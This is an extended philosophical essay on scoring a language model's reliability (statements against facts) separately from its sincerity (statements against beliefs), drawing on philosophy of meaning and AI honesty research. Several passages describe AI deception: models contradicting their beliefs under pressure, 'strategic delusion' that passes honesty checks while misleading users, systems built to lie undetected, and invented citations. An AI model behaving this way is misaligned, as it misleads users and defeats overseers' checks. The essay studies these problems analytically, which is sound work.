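# Measuring whether a language model's statements track the world, apart from whether they are sincere

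## Three things to compare: the facts, what the model believes and what it says

A large language model is a program that continues text, and people now ask such programs questions as they would consult a reference book or a knowledgeable friend. A model's reply can be true or false, and it can agree or disagree with what the model itself treats as true. Researchers in AI safety care about both properties and have often conflated them. Anyone who knows the facts can check a statement, but we can't simply look up what a model believes, so it would be very useful to measure how well a model's statements track the world without first settling whether the model is sincere.

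Suppose someone asks a model whether the poverty rate in the United States in 2020 was above 5%. The rate was 11.4%, so the right answer is yes. This example comes from *The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025), which tests whether models contradict their own beliefs under pressure. We can compare three things: the fact, the answer the model believes, and the answer it gives. Comparing the fact with the belief over many questions measures the model's belief accuracy, the share of its beliefs that are true. Comparing the belief with the statement measures its sincerity, or whether it says what it believes, which AI papers usually call honesty. Comparing the fact with the statement measures its reliability, or how well its statements match or predict the facts, whatever it believes.

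Ren and colleagues define a model's belief as the answer it gives when nothing pressures it to lie, provided that its answers to related questions are consistent with that answer. This working definition leaves open whether models believe things as people do. There is some evidence that attributing beliefs to models is useful. In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder (2026) inferred a single hidden quantity from a model's outputs, interpreted it as a degree of belief, and tested whether an observer could use it to predict the model's responses to new prompts. They concluded that this was possible for highly capable models, and predictability broadly rose with capability. A weak model may therefore have no stable belief on a question for its statement to match.

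On a yes-or-no question, where the model does have a belief and does answer, four cases are possible.

| Case | The model believes | The model says | How it might come about |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sincere and right | Above 5% | Above 5% | A plain question to a well-informed model |
| Sincere and wrong | Not above 5% | Not above 5% | The model picked up a mistaken figure in training |
| Insincere and false | Above 5% | Not above 5% | A user wants a press release claiming that poverty has nearly vanished |
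| Insincere yet true | Not above 5% | Above 5% | The model holds the mistaken figure but gives in to a user who insists on the right one |

Philosophers have long used cases like the one in the last row to separate lying from saying something false. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception* (2008) includes one from Jean-Paul Sartre's story "The Wall". Pablo Ibbieta, a prisoner in the Spanish Civil War, wants to mislead guards who are asking where his comrade Ramon Gris is. He believes Gris is with his cousins but tells the guards that Gris is in the cemetery. Gris happens to be there, and the guards arrest him. The most widely accepted definition of lying requires only that the speaker believe the statement false and intend the hearer to accept it, so Ibbieta lied even though his statement was true.

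Checking the model's answer against the poverty statistics shows whether the answer is true, but not whether the model believes it. A true answer could state a true belief or contradict a false one (the first and last rows of the table), and a false answer could be a mistake or a lie. For a single yes-or-no answer, any two of the comparisons determine the third. For example, if the belief was wrong and the model contradicted it, the statement must have been true. This doesn't hold for questions with more than two possible answers, since a model could believe that the rate was 8%, say that it was 3%, and be wrong on both counts. Rates over a whole set of questions don't determine one another either, because they also depend on how often false beliefs and insincere statements occur on the same question. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) gives Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model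 from early 2025, 86.46% for accuracy (belief against fact) and 68.99% for honesty (statement against belief), but neither figure is the share of its statements that were true.

### Where the distinction comes from

In *Truth and truthfulness*, the philosopher Bernard Williams (2002) called the two sides of the distinction Accuracy and Sincerity. He imagines a small society without writing, whose members see different things from different places. Each knows something the others need, so they do best if they pool what they know. For this to work well, they need two kinds of disposition. Accuracy is taking trouble to acquire correct beliefs and pass them on in a reliable form, and Sincerity is saying what one actually believes. Someone can be accurate without being sincere, as when a hunter knows exactly where his prey is but doesn't tell the others the truth because he wants to keep it for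 his family.

Williams needs both sincerity and accuracy because anyone who depends on other people's word needs them to be "not just sincere but correct". But his Accuracy differs from belief accuracy, which is a plain success rate and gives no credit for care. His Accuracy is a virtue, a matter of effort and of resistance to wishful thinking, and a careful person can still be wrong. The review of *Truth and Truthfulness* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews gives the example of someone who shouts that a bear is coming when the figure approaching is an enemy in a bear suit. The shout is false, even though it is sincere and the person may have taken all the care that the situation allowed.

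Williams also remarks that the people in his story are "not just recording devices". They have beliefs and can consider whether to express them, which is why Sincerity applies to them. With a thermometer, we can only compare the reading with the temperature. It is not obvious whether a language model is more like the thermometer or the hunter, and the answer determines whether it has beliefs that we can compare with its statements.

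An example from Williams shows a limit of the three comparisons. A woman who has been opening your mail tells you, "Someone has been opening your mail." She believes what she says, and it is true, so her statement belongs in the first row of the table. But you will assume that someone else did it, as she intended. Williams concludes that being trustworthy in speech requires more than not lying. Scoring statements one by one will miss this kind of deceit, however exact the scoring is.

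In AI research the distinction owes its currency largely to Evans, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues (2021), in *Truthful AI*, a proposal for standards that AI systems should meet in what they assert. They define three properties, one for each pair:

- A system is truthful if, for every statement S, whenever it states S, S is true.
- It is honest if, whenever it states S, it believes S.
- It is undeluded if, whenever it believes S, S is true.

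A system that is honest and undeluded must be truthful, because it says only what it believes and believes only what is true. The reverse does not follow, because a system could in principle state only truths while believing none of them. Evans and colleagues nevertheless call a fully truthful system "almost guaranteed" to be honest, presumably because a system that repeatedly contradicted its beliefs would be unlikely to say something true every time. They add that a system that believes nothing and says nothing trivially satisfies all three conditions, so developers must also aim for useful answers. In practice, Evans and colleagues treat truthfulness as a matter of degree.

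They recommend holding AI systems to truthfulness rather than honesty alone, partly because one can check whether a statement is true without knowing what the system believes. Verifying honesty requires finding out what it believes, and a developer who wanted a system that could lie undetected might build one whose workings nobody can interpret. Honesty also has a loophole that they call strategic delusion. If training rewards both honesty and a convenient falsehood, the system can satisfy both by coming to believe the falsehood. It then passes every honesty check while misleading everyone who relies on it. They see a separate difficulty in networks of AI systems without clear boundaries. Such a network could put out a falsehood although no identifiable part of it said anything that it did not believe, much as a company spokesperson may believe what she tells the public while other staff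 know it to be false.

Evans and colleagues concede that truthfulness is also difficult to assess, because often nobody knows what is true. Their proposed standard therefore targets "negligent falsehoods", statements that are unacceptably likely to be false and that an AI system could feasibly have recognised as such. Applying it doesn't require knowing what the system believes, but it does require judging what a system of its time ought to have known. The standard is also deliberately narrow, and the woman with the mail would pass it. Evans and colleagues include avoiding misleading truths in a broader notion of truthfulness, which they think is too vague to enforce for now.

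Later papers use these terms differently. *Self-Critique-Guided Curiosity Refinement* (2025) defines honesty as the ability to give "accurate, truthful, and non-deceptive responses", which covers at least two of the comparisons. *On the Trustworthiness of Generative Foundation Models* (2025) lists honesty under truthfulness, alongside hallucination (plausible but incorrect answers) and sycophancy (agreeing with the user instead of giving the facts). In *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025), lies are a subset of untruths, so Ibbieta did not lie and the fourth row of the table has no name. If a test of "honesty" only compares answers with the facts, a model with more knowledge will score higher, whether or not its answers match its beliefs.

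### How a language model comes to say something

A language model writes its answer one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of one. At each step it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, and the software around it usually picks one at random according to those probabilities. Because of this process, called sampling, the same model can answer the same question differently on two occasions. If it is asked a yes-or-no question about the poverty rate twenty times, it might answer "yes" seventeen times and "no" three times. A single answer is therefore weak evidence of the model's reliability, which is a rate over many answers. The three "no" answers also contradict what the model usually says without anything resembling a motive, so a mismatch between statement and belief need not be a lie.

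The probabilities come from training. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token in a large body of text, whose writers disagree with one another and are frequently wrong. Developers then train it further, on examples of good answers and on ratings of its own answers, until it behaves like an assistant. *Worldviews in Large Language Models* (2026) describes one account of this process, in which pretraining gives the model a range of characters and the later training selects and refines one of them, the "Assistant", with its own goals, beliefs and values. There are other accounts, but everyone agrees that the later training shapes what a model says, so a high or low score may reflect a developer's choices as much as the model's knowledge.

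Further training can apparently change a model's beliefs too. *Training language models on first-person reactions can instil the beliefs behind them* (2026) reports experiments in which small open models acquired beliefs about themselves that persisted when the models took on other roles. Models that came to believe they were worthless were less likely to state a need of their own than models that came to believe they were worthy. The gap was 12.5 to 15.3 percentage points in four of the sets of experiments and 6.9 in a fifth. Factual accuracy changed much less. In two of the models it differed by at most 2.5 points between negative and positive beliefs, though in a third, Qwen3-8B, it was 1.5 to 5.5 points lower with the negative ones. These beliefs were about the model's own worth, and beliefs about poverty statistics may not shift as readily. Still, one cannot assume that training changes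 what a model says but leaves its beliefs alone.

The developer's standing instructions, the role a user assigns and the wording of the question are all part of the text that the model continues, so they also change how likely it is to give each answer. A model that says "above 5%" to a student may say "below 5%" when asked to speak as a campaign spokesman. A reliability score therefore applies to a model in a particular kind of setting.

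### The question in three parts

Under the definitions in *Truthful AI*, it seems clear that one can measure a model's reliability without knowing whether it is sincere, since the checker needs only statements and facts. It is harder to decide, before checking, which outputs count as statements about the world and what would make them true. If the campaign spokesman's line is part of a play, for example, it is not obvious that it should be counted.

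In principle, one can measure sincerity without knowing the facts, by comparing what a model says with what it believes, so one could test it even on a question that no one has yet resolved. The test does require access to the model's beliefs. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) distinguishes dishonesty, stating what the system "believes" to be false, from incompetence, stating a falsehood that it assesses as true. It adds that the concept of honesty is "operationally undefined" where researchers have no insight into what a model assesses as true. As strategic delusion shows, a sincerity score obtained without the facts may be correct and still give a user no information about whether to rely on the answer.

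A high reliability score may not carry over to new questions if one doesn't know why it was high. Ibbieta's guards found their man where Ibbieta said he would be, but they would have been unwise to act on his next tip. Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) describe a version of this problem for AI in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*. Developers train a system to answer questions about the weather from station reports, rewarding correct answers about temperature, rainfall and wind, which they can check. Later they ask it about sunshine, which they have not measured. One system might give its own best estimate, while another might give whatever answer its evaluators would mark as correct. If the evaluators make no mistakes on the checked questions, both systems score the same on them, but their answers about sunshine may differ. Friedl and colleagues prove that no training method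 that relies on feedback and looks only at behaviour is guaranteed to produce the honest system, even if all the feedback during training is right. Their theorem concerns training and rules out only certainty, so it doesn't settle how much a good record on checked questions should raise confidence about unchecked ones. That depends on what else one knows about the system.

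## Deciding what a statement is supposed to indicate

The height of the mercury in a thermometer depends on air pressure as well as temperature, so one could also use the column as a pressure gauge. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Theories of Mental Content* uses this example to show that what a device measures depends on its function. We have to decide whether the column's readings are about temperature or pressure before we can say how reliable it is. In the same way, we have to decide what a source's sentences are about before we can say how reliable the source is.

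Deciding what a sentence is supposed to indicate means fixing its truth conditions, the way the world must be for it to be true. This is easy for "The poverty rate in the United States in 2020 was above 5%" and harder for "Poverty is low these days". Philosophers also disagree about what gives any sentence its truth conditions. One family of theories ties them to indication, the relation that smoke has to fire. These theories appeal to anyone who wants to measure reliability, because they explain meaning by something observable, but in their simplest form they imply that every source is perfectly reliable.

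### From smoke to sentences

In "Meaning" (1957), Paul Grice distinguished natural from non-natural meaning. When we say that Colleen's spots mean measles, we are talking about natural meaning, and we have to take the claim back if she turns out to be healthy. The sentence "Colleen has measles" has non-natural meaning, because it means that she has measles whether or not she does. Only non-natural meaning allows for falsehood, so only things that have it can be more or less truthful. Roughly, Grice held that a speaker means something by an utterance if she intends it to affect her hearers through their recognising that intention. But intentions are themselves about things, and several later philosophers wanted to explain how anything comes to be about anything, starting from natural signs.

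Fred Dretske made the most exact attempt in *Knowledge and the Flow of Information* (1981). By his definition, a signal carries the information that P only if the probability of P, given the signal and what the receiver already knows, is exactly 1. A probability of 0.95 isn't enough, because errors would build up as information passed along a chain. If the errors were independent, ten links of 0.95 each would all hold only about 60% of the time. No real signal reaches 1 by itself, so Dretske assumed certain channel conditions, such as intact wiring in a fuel gauge. Because this definition leaves no room for false information, he turned to functions in *Explaining Behavior* (1988). There, a state represents whatever it has the function of indicating, and it can fail to do so, as a broken gauge does.

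In work from the 1970s, Hartry Field asked why a hearer would want truth conditions for other people's sentences and beliefs. We may be able to explain what goes on in a person's head without mentioning truth, but we also use people as sources of information. If a friend who is reliable about the weather says that it is raining, I can conclude that it is, provided I know that her sentence is true just when it is raining. So the reliability of speakers gives us a reason to assign truth conditions to what they say. But we shouldn't assign whatever truth conditions would make a speaker most reliable. My friend may be reliable about the weather and unreliable about the stock market, and I can discover this only if her words keep their ordinary meanings on both subjects.

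Signalling games show how a sign could acquire a meaning from use alone. David Lewis introduced them in *Convention* (1969), using the example of Paul Revere and the sexton of the Old North Church. The sexton sees whether the British are coming by land or by sea and hangs one lantern or two, and Revere acts on the signal. The opposite code would have worked equally well, but once both men follow this one, neither gains by switching alone, and one lantern means "by land". Brian Skyrms showed in *Signals* (2010) that such codes can arise through trial-and-error learning or evolution, even among creatures that understand nothing. He measured a signal's informational content by how far it changes the probabilities of the possible states.

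Suppose that attacks by land and by sea are equally likely, and that a careless sexton hangs one lantern on 90% of the nights when the attack is by land and 20% of the nights when it is by sea. One lantern then raises the probability of an attack by land from 50% to about 82%. Skyrms can call a single signal misleading if it raises the probability of something false. But if the sexton chose his lanterns at random, they would not change the probabilities, so they would have no informational content. A scorer would want to say that one lantern still means "by land" and that this sexton's signals are useless.

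### The disjunction problem

Jerry Fodor gave the best-known version of the underlying problem in 1984. Suppose a night watchman on a farm shouts "dog" a hundred times in a year, at ninety dogs and at ten foxes that he sees badly at dusk. If his shout means that there is a dog, he was right 90% of the time. But if a sign means whatever it reliably accompanies, his shout means that there is a dog or a fox, and he was right every time. If he also shouts at a stuffed dog, we can add stuffed dogs to the meaning. His score is 100% by definition, so we learn nothing about him from it. Fodor and his opponents were mostly concerned with symbols in the mind, but the problem has the same structure for words.

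One remedy is to look only at what the sign accompanies when conditions are good. Robert Stalnaker applied this idea to belief in *Inquiry* (1984), in a passage that Stanley's *“Assertion” and Intentionality* quotes and discusses. For Stalnaker, believing something is being in a state that, under optimal conditions, a person is in only if the thing is true, and because it is true. The model is tree rings, which give a tree's age if the weather has been normal. Likewise, in daylight and at close range, the watchman shouts only at dogs, so his shout means "dog", and his shouts at foxes at dusk are errors.

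Fodor asked why the meaning that the shout has in daylight should still apply at dusk. We could equally say that it means "dog" by day and "dog or fox" by night. Good conditions also don't settle which link in the causal chain the shout is about, because even at noon it tracks a dog-like pattern on the watchman's retina as reliably as it tracks the dog. The theory must also say which conditions are optimal, and it can't define them as the ones in which he gets it right, because that presupposes the meaning we were trying to explain. Barry Loewer, whom Stanley quotes, requires that a theory of this kind specify its conditions without mentioning beliefs or meanings. Scorers face a practical version of the same problem, because if they may declare the conditions abnormal after seeing a mistake, they can excuse every mistake.

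Stalnaker identifies the content of a belief with the set of possible worlds in which it is true, so any two beliefs that are true in all possible worlds have the same content. Stanley remarks that there would then be only one mathematical truth, and that we all know it, since we all know that 0 = 0. Stalnaker replies, among other things, that sentences with the same content can be used to assert different things, but Stanley isn't convinced by what he says about mathematics. A scorer who used this definition of content could not distinguish a model that had proved a hard theorem from one that had written "0 = 0".

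Another remedy appeals to function. If rabbits evolved neurons that fire at dogs and make the rabbits freeze, and rabbits with these neurons survived better, then the neurons' function is to register dogs. When they fire at a fox, they are malfunctioning. But freezing at anything that looks like a dog would have protected the rabbits equally well, so selection doesn't obviously favour "dog" over "dog look-alike". Millikan and Karen Neander reply that only real dogs eat rabbits. Nicholas Agar answers that the neurons must then mean something like "predator of such and such a kind", since being a predator is what makes a dog dangerous.

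Functions can also come from learning, as in Dretske's later theory. Suppose the farmer trained the watchman on dogs until he shouted correctly, and the watchman began shouting at foxes only afterwards. Fodor objects that if a fox had passed at dusk on the last day of training, the watchman would have shouted then too. He may therefore have learned "dog or fox" rather than "dog". The theory can't appeal to the farmer's intention to teach him about dogs, because that would explain the shout's meaning by what the farmer had in mind, and the theory was supposed to explain meaning without assuming any. It is similarly unclear what training taught the weather system that Friedl and colleagues describe.

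In Fodor's own solution, asymmetric dependence, when one cause's effect depends on another's but not the reverse, the cause that doesn't depend on the other fixes the meaning. The watchman shouts at foxes only because he mistakes them for dogs, so if dogs stopped making him shout, foxes would too. If he got better glasses and stopped shouting at foxes, he would still shout at dogs. This seems to give the right answer for the watchman, and it gives a reason for treating the foxes as mistakes. But it has trouble with causes that bypass perception, such as an electrode in the brain, which could trigger a mental symbol even if dogs no longer did. It also has trouble with things that nobody can tell apart. When people couldn't distinguish jadeite from nephrite, neither mineral's effect on them had a one-way dependence on the other's. The most serious difficulty is explaining why the dependence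 should hold at all. The natural explanation is that "dog" means dog and foxes look like dogs, which again uses the meaning to explain the meaning.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, philosophers have not agreed on a solution. It also describes a possibility raised by Angela Mendelovici, that people might have a mental symbol for being intrinsically heavy, a property that nothing has, and apply it consistently to the same objects. They would always be wrong in the same way. A theory that takes a symbol's meaning from the cases in which it is applied correctly cannot describe this, because there are no such cases. A scoring method should be able to describe it, since a score of zero has to be possible.

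### Hearing about the rain through a sentence

Ruth Millikan also explains meaning by functions, but she gives words functions of their own. *The Language-Thought Partnership* explains that a form of words survives because its effects suit speakers and hearers often enough that speakers keep using it and hearers keep responding to it. For sentences that state facts, the function is roughly to produce true beliefs in hearers. Her favourite comparison is the dance of the honey bee. Other bees can follow the dance to nectar without any bee having to think about what another believes, but they reach the nectar only if the dance's shape and angle correspond to its location according to a certain rule. That rule gives the dance truth conditions, and a dance that breaks it sends the bees to the wrong place.

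Something with a function of this kind needs to perform it only often enough to be worth keeping. Millikan points out that people may blink more often at things that would never have hit the eye than at things that would have. Similarly, a sentence can keep its truth conditions despite a great deal of lying and error. Lewis's account of convention, by contrast, requires nearly everyone to conform. Millikan's account suits a scorer because a sentence's meaning stays fixed while its users' reliability varies.

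In *Beyond Concepts* (2017), Millikan argued that sentences can carry information about the world in the way that dark clouds do. *Ruth Millikan/Beyond Concepts*, a set of notes by Bar-On that Millikan lightly edited, sets out the argument. Millikan considers Dretske's requirement that a sign give what it signifies a probability of 1 too strict, because animals learn from signs that merely go together with something in the places where they live. The same tracks may mean quail in one wood and pheasant in the next. She requires only that the thing signified be there and that the sign correspond to it for the same reason that such signs generally do. A true sentence used in the normal way meets both conditions. In Sartre's story, the answer Pablo Ibbieta gave the guards was true only by luck, so it failed the second condition and, on this account, carried no information about where Gris was.

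Millikan concludes that understanding a sentence is a form of perception. We can hear rain on a roof or on snow, and we can hear about it in English when somebody says, "It's raining!" *Direct Perception Through Language* gives the example of a house where a dehumidifier starts to hum when the power returns after a cut. A child may simply hear the hum as the sound of the power coming back, without knowing that there is a dehumidifier. Similarly, a speaker's belief may be one of the causes of her sentence, but her hearer can learn of the rain directly from the sentence without thinking about her belief. A reliability test leaves out the speaker's belief in much the same way.

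Pierre Jacob doubts that understanding language is much like perception. Someone who sees a cup on a table also sees its shape, its colour and where it is relative to him, none of which he would learn from just being told that the cup is there. Millikan accepts this difference. Jacob adds that requests don't describe facts, and that people tell one another things nobody could perceive, such as that there is no greatest integer.

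Jacob also objects, more importantly for scoring, that hearers can't tell which fact is in question without working out what the speaker has in mind. A woman in Paris who says on the telephone that it is raining may mean in Chicago. "Everyone is asleep" is presumably about a household and not the universe, and "John's book" could be the one he wrote, bought or lost. Millikan answers that conventions settle more of this than people suppose, and that hearers can follow what a speaker is looking at or doing without forming any theory of her mind. Jacob seems to be right about at least some telephone calls, but that is no reason to give up measuring reliability apart from sincerity. We may need to know that the woman means Chicago, but we can know this without knowing whether she believes it is raining there, since she could mean Chicago even if she were lying.

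Peter Pagin's account of assertion links statements to facts through the speaker's belief. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Assertion*, he holds that an assertion is an utterance that is prima facie informative, which means that the speaker makes it partly because it is true. The speaker must believe, strongly enough, that her sentence is true, and utter it partly for that reason. The hearer must become more confident of what she said, and end up more than 50% confident. "Prima facie" allows for exceptions, since liars use the same kinds of sentence and hearers may distrust them. Jennifer Lackey's cases of speakers who pass on truths they don't themselves believe are harder to fit into the account, because the hearer may be well informed even though the speaker's belief played no part.

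The hearer's half of Pagin's account can apply to a language model even if we know nothing about the speaker's half. A plain declarative sentence prompts people to believe it, whatever produced it. To decide whether the model made the statement because it was true, in Pagin's sense, we would need to know whether it has beliefs and whether they led to the statement. To score the model's reliability, we need only the truth conditions of its sentence and some sign that the sentence was its answer rather than, say, a line in a play. Grammar and setting usually provide that. For example, "If it is raining, there will be umbrella salesmen in the street" doesn't state that it is raining, so a scorer shouldn't mark it false just because the weather is dry.

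### What fixes the content of a model's sentences

Scoring a model does not require solving the disjunction problem for English, because English words already have meanings. It is less clear whether they keep those meanings when a model produces them. Mandelkern and Linzen (2023), in *Do Language Models' Words Refer?*, illustrate the question with an example about the mathematician Giuseppe Peano. Ants crawling through sand happen to trace the words "Peano proved that arithmetic is incomplete". Luke, a student who has read one short and mistaken article, sends the same words in a text message. The ants have said nothing, but Luke has said something false about Peano, because Kurt Gödel proved that result. The question is whether a model that produces this sentence is more like the ants or more like Luke.

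Luke's only substantial belief about Peano fits Gödel, and he couldn't tell the two men apart. When he says "Peano", he still refers to Peano, because he picked up the name from a community whose use of it goes back to Peano. This view is called externalism and comes from Saul Kripke and Hilary Putnam. It also explains how someone who can't tell an elm from a beech can still say something false by pointing at an elm and calling it a beech. If Luke's beliefs had determined whom the name refers to, he would have said something true about Gödel. A source could then be very confused and still rarely be wrong, which is the disjunction problem again.

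The argument against models was that they receive only strings of symbols, and that form alone can't determine reference. Mandelkern and Linzen reply that the strings have histories of use, which may be enough to determine what the words refer to even if the model has no access to those histories. They imagine a man called Izzy who has lived since birth in a sensory deprivation chamber and knows the world only through text on a screen. They think most people would accept that Izzy can refer to Peano. Whether a model can do the same depends on whether it belongs to the speech community in the relevant way, which they leave open.

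Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever had reached a similar conclusion in *Making AI Intelligible* (2021), but they thought the existing externalist theories were too closely tailored to humans to apply unchanged. Mandelkern and Linzen think the standard theories may suffice. Patrick Butlin (2021) allows that chatbots' words refer but denies that the words of bare language models do. Harvey Lederman and Kyle Mahowald (2024) hold that models don't belong to our speech communities, but that their words still refer because the models are causally sensitive to whether the text they learn from is intelligible.

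Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, reject all of this. They argue that words have a literal meaning only if whoever produces them has the right intentions, and that models have none. In one of their examples, Sita sees a sports bat stuck in a window, mistakes it for the flying animal and says, "A bat is stuck in the window." Everyone else can see what it is and takes her to mean the sports bat. Most people would still judge that she said something false, so her intention outweighs her hearers' natural reading. More generally, they argue, any string of letters could belong to countless possible languages, and only a speaker's attitudes connect it with one of them. These attitudes may be implicit, as they are in a child.

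Hattiangadi and Schoubye argue that models lack even implicit attitudes, because developers train them only to predict tokens and because the token for "bat" receives the same vector (the list of numbers that encodes it) whichever kind of bat the text is about. The point about vectors holds only for the first step of processing. Later layers combine each token's vector with information from the surrounding words, so "bat" ends up with different vectors in a text about caves and a text about cricket. Hattiangadi and Schoubye could still deny that a difference between vectors amounts to an intention. And if the text doesn't settle which kind of bat it is about, there may be no fact about which kind the model meant.

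Hattiangadi and Schoubye disagree with Mandelkern and Linzen about what a speaker must intend in order to take over a word's reference from others. Kripke said that someone who hears the name "Napoleon" and gives it to his pet aardvark isn't referring to the emperor, because he doesn't intend to use the name as others do. Mandelkern and Linzen accept at most a very weak requirement, an implicit intention to go along with one's community, and see no clear argument that models can't have it. Hattiangadi and Schoubye reply that a general intention like this might determine which language someone is speaking, but that more specific intentions are also needed.

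*Beyond Hooking Onto the World* (2026) grants that the history of words may explain how a model's output connects with earlier human uses, but objects that reference is too thin if it is only a link from a token through the training data to an object. It also considers relational grounding, the idea that a word's meaning may depend partly on its relations to other words. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) argues that describing models as "stochastic parrots" is justified only if meaning requires reference and communicative intentions. On other theories, a word's meaning consists in its relations to other words or its role in thought, and models could have meaning in that sense. The paper cites evidence that Llama-2 models internally represent places and times in an orderly way, but warns that a match between internal states and the world doesn't show that the model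 represents the world.

However, relations between words are not enough to score a statement. Putnam imagined a planet, Twin Earth, where the stuff in the lakes looks and behaves like water but is chemically different. Before anyone knew the chemistry, people on both planets would have drawn the same inferences with the word "water", yet they were talking about different liquids. To check a statement about "water", we need to know which liquid it is about.

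A model's training may well explain why it says what it does, but it is a poor guide to what would make its words true. So training probably can't fix what a model's sentences mean the way the farmer's training was supposed to for the watchman. Pretraining rewards only the prediction of text, and if later training gave answers the function of winning approval, a pleasing falsehood would count as a success. Appealing to what the developers wanted the model to learn might avoid this problem, but it would bring their intentions into the account.

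The remaining option is to let a reader's interpretation settle what a statement indicates. Mandelkern and Linzen allow that an observer can interpret the ants' trail, as someone might treat an eagle's flight as an omen, but the observer adds that meaning. A reader free to add any meaning could make any sentence true, so the reading used for scoring has to follow the public conventions of English and take account of the question that was asked. Even the sceptics can accept this constrained reading. Hattiangadi and Schoubye describe hallucinations as sentences that are false "on their most natural interpretation", and they hold that people can gain true beliefs and even knowledge from a model's outputs. If the sceptics are right, a reliability score would be the same number, but it would measure how far sentences on their natural reading match the facts, not how often the model has literally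 said something true.

### Fixing the content before looking at the score

A scorer should use the public language and the context to decide what a sentence means before checking whether the source got it right. The scorer must not use the record being scored to make that decision. Otherwise, the scorer can always find an interpretation on which the source did well, and a high score may show only that the scorer looked for one.

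The choice of what a symbol means can affect how accurate it appears. Robert Rupert proposed that a mental symbol for a natural kind (such as a species or a chemical substance) means the kind that is most efficient at causing it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives an example with thirteen encounters, in which the symbol occurs in four of six encounters with the first kind, all three with the second and one of four with the third. On Rupert's theory, the symbol therefore means the second kind. It occurs every time that kind is present, which is the best rate in the record because we chose the meaning by looking for the highest rate. Yet only three of the symbol's eight occurrences, or 38%, came with the second kind. If it meant the first kind instead, it would detect four cases out of six, and 50% of its occurrences would be correct. Rupert was explaining what symbols mean, but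 a scorer who used his method to assign meanings could not treat the resulting detection rate as an independent measure of accuracy.

This rule allows a statement's meaning to depend on people's track record of using it, but not on the model's answers on the test. "It's raining" probably means what it does because people have often enough said it when it was raining, as Millikan thinks. The rule also allows people to learn from a source that is always wrong. If a model answers "no" whenever the truth is "yes", and "yes" whenever it is "no", a user who knows this can recover the facts from its answers. The "no" is still false, and a scorer who redefined it as "yes" would hide the habit that the user needs to know about.

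The rule is hard to apply to many sentences because they don't have definite truth conditions to fix in advance. Hattiangadi and Schoubye give the example of Malik, a five-year-old boy who is 130 centimetres tall. "Malik is quite tall" is true if we compare him with other boys his age and false if we compare him with people in general. If the question mentioned his school class, the scorer can use that as the comparison. Otherwise the scorer has to choose one. Even with the right comparison, there is no exact height at which "quite tall" begins. Millikan thinks more careful rules wouldn't help, because such words have no sharp boundaries and apply to whatever is close enough for the purposes of the conversation. Some philosophers, including Elizabeth Fricker, think an utterance isn't an assertion if the hearer can't fully determine its content. Others disagree, and excluding all such utterances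 would remove a good deal of ordinary speech.

Names that refer to nothing cause a different problem, which is important for models because they sometimes cite studies that don't exist. Gottlob Frege held that "Kepler died in misery" presupposes, but does not state, that Kepler existed. J. L. Austin thought that a statement about the present King of France misfires, as a legal act does when someone uses the wrong words. On these views, a sentence reporting the findings of an invented study may be neither true nor false. A scorer who left out such sentences for that reason would fail to penalize one of the model's worst faults, so it seems better to decide beforehand to count them as false.

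A hedged answer can be too easy to make literally true. "The poverty rate may have been above 5%" is hard to get wrong, and "It was probably above 5%" says more but still isn't refuted if the rate was 4%. Hedges also suggest things they don't state. If someone asks where John spends the summer and hears "Somewhere in Canada", they will infer that the speaker doesn't know exactly where, which may be false even if the answer is true. A scorer may choose to mark only what the sentence states, but should then say that a good score doesn't cover what readers were led to infer.

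Asking narrower questions, such as whether the rate was above 5%, avoids some of these choices. The score then describes how the model answers narrow questions, which may not be how people use it. With free text, the choices can affect the score more than the model's errors do. Suppose a model gives a hundred answers, of which forty are vague or hedged and sixty are definite, and fifty-four of the definite ones are true. Leaving out the vague or hedged answers gives a score of 90%, counting them all as true gives 94%, and counting them all as failures gives 54%. A published score is hard to interpret unless it appears with the reading rules and the share of answers they excluded.

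## Whether an insincere source can still be a good one

After settling what a model's sentences mean, we have to decide whether to check the model like a thermometer, by its accuracy alone, or like a witness. If it is more like a witness, a good record of true statements may not be worth much until we know the model was sincere.

The philosopher Edward Craig distinguished informants from mere sources of information. In *Knowledge and the State of Nature* (1990), he argued that people use the concept of knowledge to mark out sources worth consulting. MacBain (2004), in *Epistemic Analysis and the Possibility of Good Informants*, explains that a good informant believes the right answer and has a property that inquirers can detect and that goes with being right. A lookout on a roof, for example, is likely to be right about who is coming up the road. A good informant also cooperates and can understand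 why the inquirer wants to know, which a mere source can't do. Petruzella (2025), in *The Inconsistency Critique*, gives the example of a thermometer. We check its calibration, but we don't challenge its readings or accept its corrections. People can be mere sources too, as when someone's wet umbrella shows that it is raining before she speaks.

Craig ties knowledge to informants and holds that someone who lacks the relevant belief is at most a potential source of information. On his account, a reliability score alone could never show that a model is a good informant. But the score could supply the detectable property, and a user who only wants the facts may not need more. Craig also thought that people set the standard for knowing very high because they recommend informants to strangers whose needs they can't foresee. Richard Feldman objected that this standard is too demanding for someone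 who just wants to know where to get good coffee. A published score avoids this problem because each user can decide whether 90% is good enough.

### The creationist teacher and the consistent liar

In *Learning from Words* (2008), Jennifer Lackey argues that we can gain knowledge from people who don't believe what they tell us. Her first case is Stella, a devout Christian who teaches fourth grade. Stella believes in creationism on faith but admits that the evidence against it is overwhelming, and she thinks a teacher should present whatever the evidence best supports. According to Philosophy Now's review of the book, she does some research and tells her class that "Modern-day Homo sapiens evolved from Homo erectus." Her pupils believe her, and it is hard to deny that they have learned something.

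In the second, stranger case, which Graham (2016) retells in full in *Testimonial Knowledge*, a brain lesion makes Bertha lie about wild animals in a fixed pattern. She says "horse" when she has seen a deer and "deer" when she has seen a horse. Her parents take her to a neurosurgeon, who can't safely remove the lesion and, without telling anyone, makes a second one that changes what she believes about the animals she sees. Now, when she sees a deer, her vision is as good as ever, but she believes it is a horse. She still lies in the old pattern, so she says it was a deer. Her beliefs about animals were reliable before the operation, when her statements weren't, but now those beliefs are wrong and nearly everything she says is true. When she tells Henry that there is a deer near the trail, he believes her, and he is right.

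If someone cured Bertha of lying and did nothing else, she would become sincere and nearly always wrong. The same could in principle happen to a model if its developers made it more honest without correcting its beliefs.
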